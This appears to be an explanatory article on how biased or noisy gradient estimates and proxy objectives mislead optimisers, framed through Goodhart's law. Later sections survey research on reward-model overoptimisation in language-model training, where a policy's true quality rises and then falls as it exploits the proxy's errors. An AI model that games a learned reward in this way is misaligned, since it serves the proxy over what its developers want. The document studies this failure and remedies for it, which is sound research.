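# How cheap gradient estimates mislead an optimiser: bias, variance and Goodhart's law

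## Objectives, gradient estimators and Goodhart's law

Gradient descent is the standard way to fit the parameters of a machine-learning model. The designer chooses a function $f$, the true objective, which gives a number for every setting $\theta$ of the parameters. Lower numbers are better unless a passage says otherwise. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ lists the slope of $f$ in each parameter and points in the direction in which $f$ rises fastest. The method takes a small step the other way, and repeats:

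$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla f(\theta),$$

where the step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Few optimisers in practice have $\nabla f$. They use a gradient estimator, a cheaper procedure that returns an approximate gradient $g$, and step along $-g$ instead. Some errors in $g$ do no lasting harm. Others carry the optimiser to a poor solution, and the result then resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its worth once people steer by it.

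### Why the exact gradient is often out of reach

The most common reason to estimate the gradient is the size of the training set. A model's error on $n$ training examples is an average of $n$ terms, so an exact step takes about $n$ times as much computation as a step based on one example. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a survey, gives the example of a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one, where the exact method does ten times the work for the same step. For well-behaved (strongly convex) objectives, the work needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum grows like $n\log(1/\epsilon)$ for the exact method and like $1/\epsilon$ for the single-example method. With a billion examples and $\epsilon$ at one in a thousand, these are roughly seven billion and one thousand, ignoring constants. Most training therefore uses a mini-batch, a small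 random sample of examples, at each step.

Long computations are another obstacle, because the chain rule has to be applied backwards through every operation. When an output depends on thousands of successive operations, engineers often stop partway to save time and memory.

Some operations have no useful derivative. A spiking neuron, a unit modelled on nerve cells, outputs 1 when its input passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The output's slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Engineers instead use the slope of a smooth curve, which is one example of a surrogate.

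And some objectives can only be sampled. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, write the general problem as

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[c(x)],$$

where $x$ is a random outcome, $p_\theta$ is the distribution that the parameters determine, and $c(x)$ is the cost of that outcome. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the distribution. Reinforcement learning has this form: $p_\theta$ comes from a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action, and $c$ is the reward with its sign reversed. The average usually runs over far too many outcomes to compute, and $c$ may be a black box that returns a number and nothing else.

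### Bias and variance

A sampling estimator gives a different estimate $g$ each time it runs. Its bias is its average output minus the true gradient, $\mathbb{E}[g]-\nabla f$. Its variance measures how much its outputs spread around their average.

Suppose the true slope is 2. Estimator A returns −4 or 8 with equal chance. Its average is 2, so it has no bias, but its variance is 36. Estimator B returns 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance. Its variance is 0.01, but its average is 1, so its bias is −1. The expected squared error of a mean of $N$ independent draws is the squared bias plus the variance divided by $N$. For a single draw, that is 36 for A and 1.01 for B, so B is the better choice when only a few draws are possible. From 36 draws onward A is more accurate, because B's expected squared error stays above 1 however many draws are averaged.

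Bias is easy to create by accident. Rubab, Nsampi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Neural Antiderivatives* that an unbiased estimate of a quantity generally gives a biased gradient once it goes through a loss function. Suppose $\xi$ is 0 or 2 with equal chance, so its average is 1. The objective $f(\theta)=(\mathbb{E}[\xi\theta]-1)^2=(\theta-1)^2$ then has its minimum at $\theta=1$. Replacing the inner average with one draw and differentiating gives $2(\xi\theta-1)\xi$. Because the average of $\xi^2$ is 2, not 1, this gradient averages $4\theta-2$, which is zero at $\theta=\tfrac12$, and averaging more such gradients does not correct the error.

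The estimate is biased because the same draw appears in both factors. To fix this, Rubab and colleagues use a squared loss and a separate draw for each factor, so that the estimate $2(\xi_1\theta-1)\xi_2$ has the correct mean, $2(\theta-1)$. Putting more draws inside the loss also helps, but only gradually, since with $N$ draws the false minimum is at $N/(N+1)$.

### Two basic estimators

The pathwise estimator, also called the reparameterisation trick, applies when the outcome is a smooth function of the parameters and some independent noise. We draw the noise first, hold it fixed, and backpropagate through the sampled computation, which requires a differentiable cost. For example, if $x$ follows a bell curve centred on $\theta$, we write $x=\theta+\varepsilon$, draw $\varepsilon$, and differentiate the cost $c(\theta+\varepsilon)$ with respect to $\theta$.

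The score-function estimator needs only the value of the cost. It rests on the identity $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$:

$$\nabla f(\theta)=\int c(x)\,\nabla p_\theta(x)\,dx=\int p_\theta(x)\,c(x)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx=\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

One can estimate the gradient of an expected loss by sampling outcomes, multiplying each outcome's loss by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. Ronald Williams introduced this method to reinforcement learning in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It works for discrete outcomes such as words because it doesn't require differentiating the loss with respect to the outcome.

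The score-function estimator usually has higher variance than the pathwise estimator. Take $c(x)=x^2$, with $x$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\theta=1$ and variance 1. The true gradient is 2, and both estimators average 2, but the pathwise estimate has a variance of 4 and the score-function estimate a variance of 30. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the cost doesn't change the score-function estimator's average, because $\nabla\log p_\theta$ averages zero. Using the mean cost of 2 as the baseline reduces the variance to 18, and the best constant, 4, reduces it to 14. Mohamed and colleagues caution against a fixed ranking, because the pathwise estimator can have the higher variance when the cost is sharply peaked.

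The score-function estimator is unbiased only under certain conditions. Mohamed and colleagues give an example where $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and $\theta$, and $c(x)=x$. The average cost is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient is $+\tfrac12$, but the estimator averages $-\tfrac12$. Raising $\theta$ lowers the probability density of the existing outcomes, which the estimator counts, and adds new outcomes above the old $\theta$, which it misses because no samples fall there. Complete failures like this are rare, but near-failures are more common and show up as high variance.

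### Samples from another distribution

Samples often come from a different distribution than the one that matters, for instance from an older version of a policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping $p$ and $q$ can change its value. If $p$ is a fair coin and $q$ is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.37 nats.

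Importance weights correct for the mismatch. Each sample from $q$ receives the weight $w=p/q$, so that weighted averages over $q$ equal plain averages over $p$. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a recent method for training language-model agents, computes this ratio for every token (a word or piece of a word) by dividing the token's probability under the current model by the probability with which it was generated. The weight for a whole text is the product of these ratios. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 500 tokens gives a weight of about 145, and a ratio of 0.99 gives 0.007. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) identifies this product as the reason a few samples may dominate an update. Practitioners commonly clip extreme weights, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

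The effective sample size measures how far such domination has gone:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is 4 for four equal weights, but only 1.6, or 41% of the number of draws, for weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, gives a more extreme example, using draws from a standard normal distribution to study the region beyond five standard deviations. Only about three of ten million draws have nonzero weight.

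*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound of $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ on the effective share, where KL is the divergence from the current policy to the one that produced the samples. A divergence of one nat therefore leaves an effective share of at most 37%. The share can be much lower than the average log-ratio per token suggests. In a training run reported in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it fell below one half at step 11, when that average was only −0.15. If the log-ratios had been normally distributed with the same average, the share would have been about 74%.

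A high effective sample size is weaker evidence of a good estimate than a low one is of a bad estimate. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) find that the formula only loosely approximates what it is meant to measure, the number of direct samples from $p$ that would match the accuracy of the weighted ones. Its value always lies between 1 and $N$, so it cannot reveal that an estimator has infinite variance. It also ignores the quantity being estimated, although the same weights may estimate one average well and another very badly.

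### When a wrong estimate still helps

How wrong may $g$ be? For a small step, $f$ is nearly a straight slope, and

$$f(\theta-\alpha g)\approx f(\theta)-\alpha\, g\cdot\nabla f(\theta).$$

The inner product $g\cdot\nabla f$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. To first order, the step lowers $f$ only if this number is positive, which means that $g$ lies within 90 degrees of the true gradient. Even an inaccurate estimate can meet this descent condition. If the true gradient is $(3,1)$ and the estimate is $(1,-2)$, the second entry has the wrong sign and the angle is 82 degrees, but the inner product is 1, so a small enough step still lowers $f$.

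If the gradient of $f$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, curvature can add up to $\tfrac12 L\alpha^2\|g\|^2$ to the value of $f$ after a step. With $L=1$, the poor estimate is guaranteed to improve $f$ only for step sizes below 0.4, compared with 2 for the exact gradient. Its best guaranteed improvement is one fiftieth of the exact gradient's.

For a random estimator, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* takes averages on both sides:

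$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta_{\text{new}})]-f(\theta)\;\le\;-\alpha\,\nabla f\cdot\mathbb{E}[g]+\tfrac12\alpha^2L\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 .$$

Variance affects only the last term, which a smaller $\alpha$ reduces. Bias affects the first term, and if it gives that term the wrong sign, no choice of step size corrects it. With the evenly spread outcomes above, the estimate averages $-\tfrac12$ while the true gradient is $+\tfrac12$, so the objective increases on average for any $\alpha$.

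The condition also has to hold at every point, and it becomes harder to meet near a solution because the true gradient shrinks while a fixed bias stays the same size. Estimator B's average output had the correct sign when the true slope was 2. If its bias stays at −1, its average output reaches zero where the true slope is still 1, and the optimiser stalls there, at what is called an error floor.

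### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular wording in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators, arguably before Goodhart.

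Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation destroys the statistical relation between a goal and the proxy that stands for it. They distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the proxy's errors, which is the root of the optimiser's curse.
- Extremal: optimisation moves into regions unlike those in which people observed the relation.
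- Causal: the optimiser's own intervention breaks the relation, as when a field of windmills changes the winds that a siting model predicted.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits or corrupts the proxy.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure. In their basic model, a regulator accepts every state whose proxy value passes a threshold. Gradient descent differs slightly because it uses only a local slope and does not rank states. An error in $g$ is therefore an error about direction, whereas the usual forms of Goodhart's law concern an error about value.

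### A wrong objective or a wrong gradient

A wrong objective can mislead an optimiser even when the gradient is correct, and so can an error in the gradient of the right objective. The two problems may produce results that look the same, but they need different remedies.

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives an example of each from reinforcement learning, where designers often apply a discount factor $\gamma$, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ as much. In the first example, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after two steps. Let $p$ be the probability of taking the early reward. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the discounted return is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12p$, and following its exact gradient drives $p$ to 1. The undiscounted return is $2-p$, so a designer who cared about total reward ends up with the worst policy available.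 A more accurate gradient would not have helped, because the objective was wrong.

In the other example, the error comes from a shortcut. The correct gradient of the discounted return multiplies the contribution of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, but many algorithms omit this outer factor. Suppose an agent has one parameter, and so must choose the first of two actions with the same probability $p$ in every state. Always choosing the first action earns 1, then −2, then 100; always choosing the second earns −1, then 2, then −100. At $\gamma=0$ only the first reward should count, and the correct gradient, $2p(1-p)$, favours the first action. Without the outer factor, the second state adds $-4p(1-p)$, which makes the total negative. Exact average updates then push the agent towards a discounted return of −1 and an undiscounted return of −99, the lowest possible value of each. Comparison with a correct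 gradient would reveal this error, but not the one in the first example, because here the objective was sound and the gradient was wrong.

A wrong gradient of the right objective is also a correct gradient of a wrong objective whenever the estimator's average output is the gradient of some other function $\tilde f$. The optimiser then descends $\tilde f$ on average, a proxy that nobody chose. In the earlier example with the random number $\xi$, the faulty average $4\theta-2$ is the exact gradient of $(\theta-1)^2+\theta^2$, the true objective plus a penalty that comes from the noise. A constant bias $b$ is equivalent to adding $b\cdot\theta$ to $f$. With a single parameter, $\tilde f$ exists for any continuous average output, since one can integrate it. The disastrous shortcut above is therefore exact gradient ascent on $-2p$.

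With several parameters, $\tilde f$ need not exist. If it exists and is smooth, its mixed second derivatives are equal, so the first entry of the average gradient changes with $\theta_2$ at the same rate as the second entry changes with $\theta_1$. Nota and Thomas build a two-state problem in which the shortcut violates this condition at every point for every $\gamma$ below 1, so its update is not the gradient of any function.

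Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, found that a surrogate gradient can be the exact gradient of a different objective, or not the gradient of any objective. For a single neuron, the surrogate slope is the exact gradient of the neuron's average output under a matching amount of random noise, so the hidden objective is a smoothed version of the original. In a small network with a hidden layer, they integrated the surrogate gradient around a closed loop in parameter space and got a nonzero result, whereas a true gradient would give zero. For some weights, the surrogate gradient also had the opposite sign to the true derivative.

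An optimiser can reach the correct minimum even when its gradient estimate is not the gradient of any $\tilde f$. Let $f=\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$ and let the estimate be $(\theta_1-k\theta_2,\ \theta_2+k\theta_1)$ for some non-zero $k$. The mixed derivatives are $-k$ and $k$, so this is no function's gradient, yet its inner product with $\nabla f$ is $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$, and with small enough steps the optimiser spirals in to the correct minimum. In practice, the average update of temporal-difference learning, a standard method for predicting future reward, is not generally a gradient either, but for linear models that learn from the policy's own experience the method provably converges to a solution of bounded error. No such general guarantee can exist for the shortcut with the discount factor, given the example that ends in the worst policy. All eight popular algorithms that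 Nota and Thomas reviewed leave the factor out, though they differ in other respects. Methods of this kind have nonetheless worked well in practice, and Nota and Thomas call the reason an open question.

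## How optimisation selects for a proxy's errors

A proxy may be accurate at most points and still mislead an optimiser. When higher values are better, as with a reward, optimisation leads to the points where the proxy is highest, and there it tends to overestimate the true objective. This applies whether a designer chose the proxy or a faulty gradient estimator implies it.

### The optimiser's curse

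The effect appears even without a gradient, when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option should be expected to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

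The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. On average, the winning estimate is therefore at least as high as the best true value available, while the chosen option is worth no more than that. The gap between the winning estimate and the chosen option's true value narrows when the options' true values lie far apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their simulated figures for this narrowing, but the pattern held.

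An option can fall short of its estimate without having been a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates the inflated estimate from the regret, which is the value lost by not picking the best option. Regret depends only on which option was picked, so if all three options are worth zero, the regret is zero even if the chosen option's estimate was inflated.

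Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example in which picking the option with the highest estimate is worse on average than picking at random. Five options are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The highest of five normal draws is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate is typically near 12 among the good options and near 96 among the bad ones. A bad option has the highest estimate overall about nine times in ten. The option picked this way has an average true value of about −17, compared with −5 for a random pick.

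Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which is to pull each estimate towards a prior expectation, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisier. Suppose the chooser knows that options of this kind average −5 with a standard deviation of 15. For normal distributions, the adjusted estimate is

$$-5+\frac{15^2}{15^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate}+5),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The estimate of 12 barely moves, the estimate of 96 drops to about −3, and the good option wins.

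Arbital objects that the remedy assumes a correct prior and correct noise levels, and that a wide search will find the flaws in those too. In the example, if the chooser believes that the noise on the bad options is 10 instead of 100, the adjusted estimate is 65 and the chooser picks the bad option again.

### Climbing an error

Gradient ascent doesn't list its options and compare them. Yudkowsky argues that it nonetheless searches a space of options implicitly, and that when the estimate of value is imperfect it follows and amplifies the upward errors. To check this, write the proxy as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the error. A small step of size $\alpha$ along the proxy's gradient changes the error by about

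$$\alpha\left(\|\nabla\xi\|^2+\nabla G\cdot\nabla\xi\right).$$

The first term is never negative. If the slopes of the goal and the error are unrelated, the second term averages to zero, and the error grows step after step. The goal usually grows as well, by $\alpha(\|\nabla G\|^2+\nabla G\cdot\nabla\xi)$. The claim therefore holds, provided $\xi$ is a fixed function. If the error is fresh noise at every step, raising it at one step does not raise it at the next, and most of the noise's effects on the optimiser's path cancel.

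Fixed errors are common because they can arise without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) analyses a case caused by a model of the wrong shape. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises linearly from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at dose 0.8, then falls linearly to 0 at dose 1. An analyst has data at evenly spread doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The best fit has a slope of 0.9, so the predicted benefit is highest at dose 1, where it is 0.9 but the true benefit is 0. Gradient ascent on the fitted line, starting from dose 0, would increase the true benefit until dose 0.8 and then reduce it to 0 at dose 1.

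### Light and heavy tails

How much of a proxy gain is real? Suppose $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normal with mean zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected goal at a proxy value $m$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}.$$

If the goal and the error have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is expected to be a gain in the goal, and if the error's variance is three times the goal's, a quarter is. In both cases, a higher proxy value means a higher expected goal value. Yudkowsky's essay credits this point to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who made it against a sweeping reading of Goodhart's Curse.

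The reassurance depends on how fast normal tails thin out. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a LessWrong forum post, notes that a normal value at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. Extreme values are so rare that a high total most likely comes from moderate amounts of both goal and error. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, one enormous value is more likely than two large ones, so a very high total is nearly all goal or nearly all error. If both parts have the same heavy tail, the goal still makes up half of the total on average, by symmetry, but in any single pick it makes up either nearly all of the total or almost none.

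Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study options that score above a threshold on a proxy whose error is independent of the goal. They prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected value of the goal among these options approaches the average over all options as the threshold rises, so selecting at a high threshold barely improves the goal. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential's and the goal has no upper bound, this expected value grows without limit.

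El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out cases in which the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the error is exponential with an average of 0.1, the average goal among selected options levels off at 0.90 and stays there however strict the selection. For a power-law error, suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $(0.1/x)^3$ for $x$ of at least 0.1. Then:

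| Options kept | Proxy threshold | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| all | none | 0.50 |
| top 5% | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| top 0.04% | 2 | 0.67 |
| about one in 850,000 | 10 | 0.53 |

Moderate selection works very well here, and extreme selection gives back nearly everything.

A high overall correlation between proxy and goal offers little protection. For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that trouble can begin once the fraction of candidates kept drops below $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is the top 14%. They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how strongly its suggestions shape users' tastes. Proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate settings, but the setting with the highest proxy score had a goal score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate.

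Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and define four outcomes by what happens as the proxy threshold rises:

| Outcome | Correlation of proxy and goal among selected options | Average goal among selected options |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | reaches its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | reaches its maximum |
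| Weak | any | stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | any | falls to its minimum |

The power-law example above is weak by these definitions. The 2024 paper called it strong because it used the word to mean only that the correlation among the top options turns negative.

When the goal and the error are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find the benign outcome whenever the goal varies more than the error. If the goal has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the average goal when the proxy exceeds a high threshold $m$ is about $m(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$. The sign depends on $a+c$, the covariance of the goal with the proxy. So in the normal case, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal doesn't become harmful under selection.

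The strong case pairs an exponential goal of average 1 with a power-law error that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Above a threshold $m$, the average goal is about $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and $b$ is now the exponent of the error's tail. With $b=3$ and a threshold ten times $\eta$, the average goal is about 0.01. Oddly, a lighter error tail (a larger $b$) makes the average goal fall faster as $m$ rises, so tail weight alone doesn't determine the outcome once goal and error are linked.

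When a proxy's error is independent of the true value, selecting on the proxy also never does worse, on average, than picking at random, as the LessWrong post points out. Selection did worse than random in the ten-option example because the bad options had noisier estimates, so the error depended on the true value.

### Constraints that turn the path

In reinforcement learning, optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it, even without noise or heavy tails. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later steps. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides.

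A two-parameter example shows the mechanism. Suppose an agent faces one of two states with equal chance and acts once. Let $x$ and $y$ be its probabilities of taking the first action in each state, so each policy is a point in the unit square. The proxy reward is $2x+y$ and the true reward is $x-y$, up to a common scale. Their gradients are about 72 degrees apart, so climbing the proxy initially raises the true reward. Steepest ascent starts at the centre of the square, where the true reward is 0, and reaches the edge at $x=1$, $y=0.75$, where the true reward is 0.25. Only $y$ can still increase from there, so the path follows the edge to the corner at $x=y=1$, and the true reward falls back to 0.

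The proxy's gradient was exact and constant, and it stayed within 90 degrees of the true one. For unconstrained steps, that would have guaranteed progress. But at the wall, only the part of the gradient along the wall has any effect, and that part pointed the wrong way.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and random transition tables, with proxies that blended the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That share depends on the mix of proxies and worlds they chose, so it is hard to apply to other problems. Drops were less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward.

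Their early-stopping rule uses how much the proxy improves per unit of distance travelled through the polytope. Along a path of steepest ascent, this rate never increases. Given an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the rule stops training once the rate falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the square, the rate is 2.24 up to the wall and 1 along it. For an angle of 72 degrees, the threshold is 2.12, so the rule stops at the wall, where the true reward peaks. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees would set the threshold at 0.76 and continue to the corner.

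With a valid limit, the rule prevented every drop in the experiments. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against a drop in any possible true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising.

### Learned reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and then optimise against its score. Gao and colleagues measured the result in 2022 by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and training smaller proxy models on its verdicts. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the response with the highest proxy score out of $n$, the gold score followed

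$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is the divergence from the original policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a different formula. Independent normal errors would have produced a steady rise, so some other kind of error was at work.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how far an optimiser can go with a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is now the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, more divergence brings no further benefit and risks harm. Going by the formula alone, an increase from 600 comparisons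 to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and the results closely fit the predicted dependence on data, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost as well. They tested best-of-$n$ selection and a reweighting of sampled responses, neither of which trains a policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing, using language models as judges to compare pairs of fresh responses from the policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with a gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories. But policies trained with judges that answered directly reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a tuned reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, one policy's gold rating rose to 803 and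 then fell to 501. At that step, a policy trained with an untuned version of the same judge was rated 542.

The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold evaluator is also a learned model, and it matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. Still, the result fits the theory, because accuracy on a fixed set measures errors at typical points, while training moves the policy to other points.

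### Does ordinary training meet the conditions?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training produces the conditions for Goodhart's law even if the designer has written down the right objective. They divide a trained model's shortfall into three parts:

- approximation error, because the chosen type of model cannot represent the best solution;
- estimation error, because training uses a finite sample in place of the real distribution;
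- optimisation error, because the algorithm stops short of the best fit to that sample.

In practice all three are present. Maier and colleagues add a gap between the written objective and what the designer wants, and treat training as selection of the models with the highest proxy scores, so the tail theorems apply. Because nobody can write the true goal as a formula, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy or predict the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and call for a limit on how far developers optimise it.

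The first step applies only to estimation error. Maier and colleagues note that this is the only error that changes the objective the optimiser follows, while the other two limit how close it gets. Optimisation error can also lower the real loss. Suppose the real loss is $(\theta-1)^2$ and the loss on the sample is $(\theta-2)^2$. A run that starts at 0 and stops early at 1.2 has a real loss of 0.04, compared with 1 at the sample's minimum. The optimisation error is then −0.96, although the paper lists all three errors as never negative. This example supports early stopping, one of the paper's remedies.

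The step from unknown tails to heavy ones is weaker. Maier and colleagues reason that the discrepancy can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out, which makes heavy tails possible but doesn't show that they occur. An error that never exceeds $\delta$ in either direction has no heavy tails, and the option with the highest proxy value then has a goal value within $2\delta$ of the best achievable, however hard the optimiser searches.

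The one direct measurement suggests light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of token sequences. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring inputs also found little to exploit. Using the best input 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. However, the models were small and medium-sized, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

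The theorems also model optimisation as selection, which gradient descent is not. The LessWrong post lists this as a caveat, along with the assumption of independence. Some evidence suggests that the difference is modest in practice. Gao and colleagues found a similar relation between proxy and gold scores under best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning, although the KL divergence was much larger under reinforcement learning. Finding out how far gradient search and random sampling agree elsewhere requires an experiment that runs both on the same proxy.

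Selection and gradient ascent can in principle differ greatly in which errors they exploit, because selection responds to the size of an error and a gradient responds to its slope. Suppose the goal is $\theta$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the proxy contains a false spike of height 100 that is one millionth wide. The best of a million random draws lands on the spike 63% of the time. Gradient ascent across the interval in steps of a thousandth would land on it about once in a thousand runs.

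If the spike is replaced with a ripple, $0.01\sin(1000\,\theta)$, the proxy and the goal are almost perfectly correlated. Selection by the proxy loses at most 0.02, since the ripple never exceeds 0.01 in size. But the ripple's slope reaches 10, ten times that of the goal, so gradient ascent with very small steps gets stuck on the first crest, less than 0.007 from where it started. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, makes the related argument that a proxy's correlation with its target matters less than whether further gains in the proxy still bring gains in the target.

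## Where biased updates lead

A fixed bias usually stops the optimiser at an error floor, away from the solution. The damage depends on the shape of the objective and on how the bias changes from point to point.

### The error floor

Suppose the true objective is $f(\theta)=\tfrac12\theta^2$, so the true gradient is $\theta$ and the minimum is at 0. The estimator returns $\theta+0.5+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a step size of 0.1, each update is

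$$\theta_{\text{new}}=0.9\,\theta-0.05-0.1\,\varepsilon.$$

The average position stops changing at −0.5, because 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0.05 = −0.5. The loss there is 0.125. Noise keeps the optimiser moving around that point, and the variance $v$ of its position settles where $v=0.81v+0.01$, at about 0.053, which adds another 0.026 to the expected loss. Averaging 100 samples at every step cuts this variance a hundredfold, and a smaller step size also reduces it, but neither changes the average position of −0.5.

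The starting point determines whether anyone would notice the bias. Without noise, a run that starts at −5 approaches −0.5 from below, and its loss falls throughout. A run that starts at 5 passes the true minimum after about 23 steps and continues towards −0.5, so its loss falls almost to zero and then rises towards 0.125. Only the second run looks like an over-optimised proxy, although both use the same estimator.

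Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that the bias $b$ satisfies

$$\|b(\theta)\|^2\le m\,\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2+\zeta^2$$

at every $\theta$, with $m$ below 1. The first part of the limit shrinks along with the true gradient, and the second part, $\zeta^2$, does not. Suppose also that the gradient of $f$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, that the noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$, and that the step size $\alpha$ is at most $1/L$. Then a single step satisfies

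$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta_{\text{new}})]-f(\theta)\le\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\|b\|^2-\|\nabla f\|^2\right)+\frac{\alpha^2L\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Apart from the noise, a step helps on average whenever the bias is shorter than the true gradient, whichever way the bias points. Inserting the limit on $b$ and averaging over $T$ steps gives

$$\text{average of }\|\nabla f\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\,(f(\theta_0)-f^*)}{\alpha T(1-m)}+\frac{\alpha L\sigma^2}{1-m}+\frac{\zeta^2}{1-m},$$

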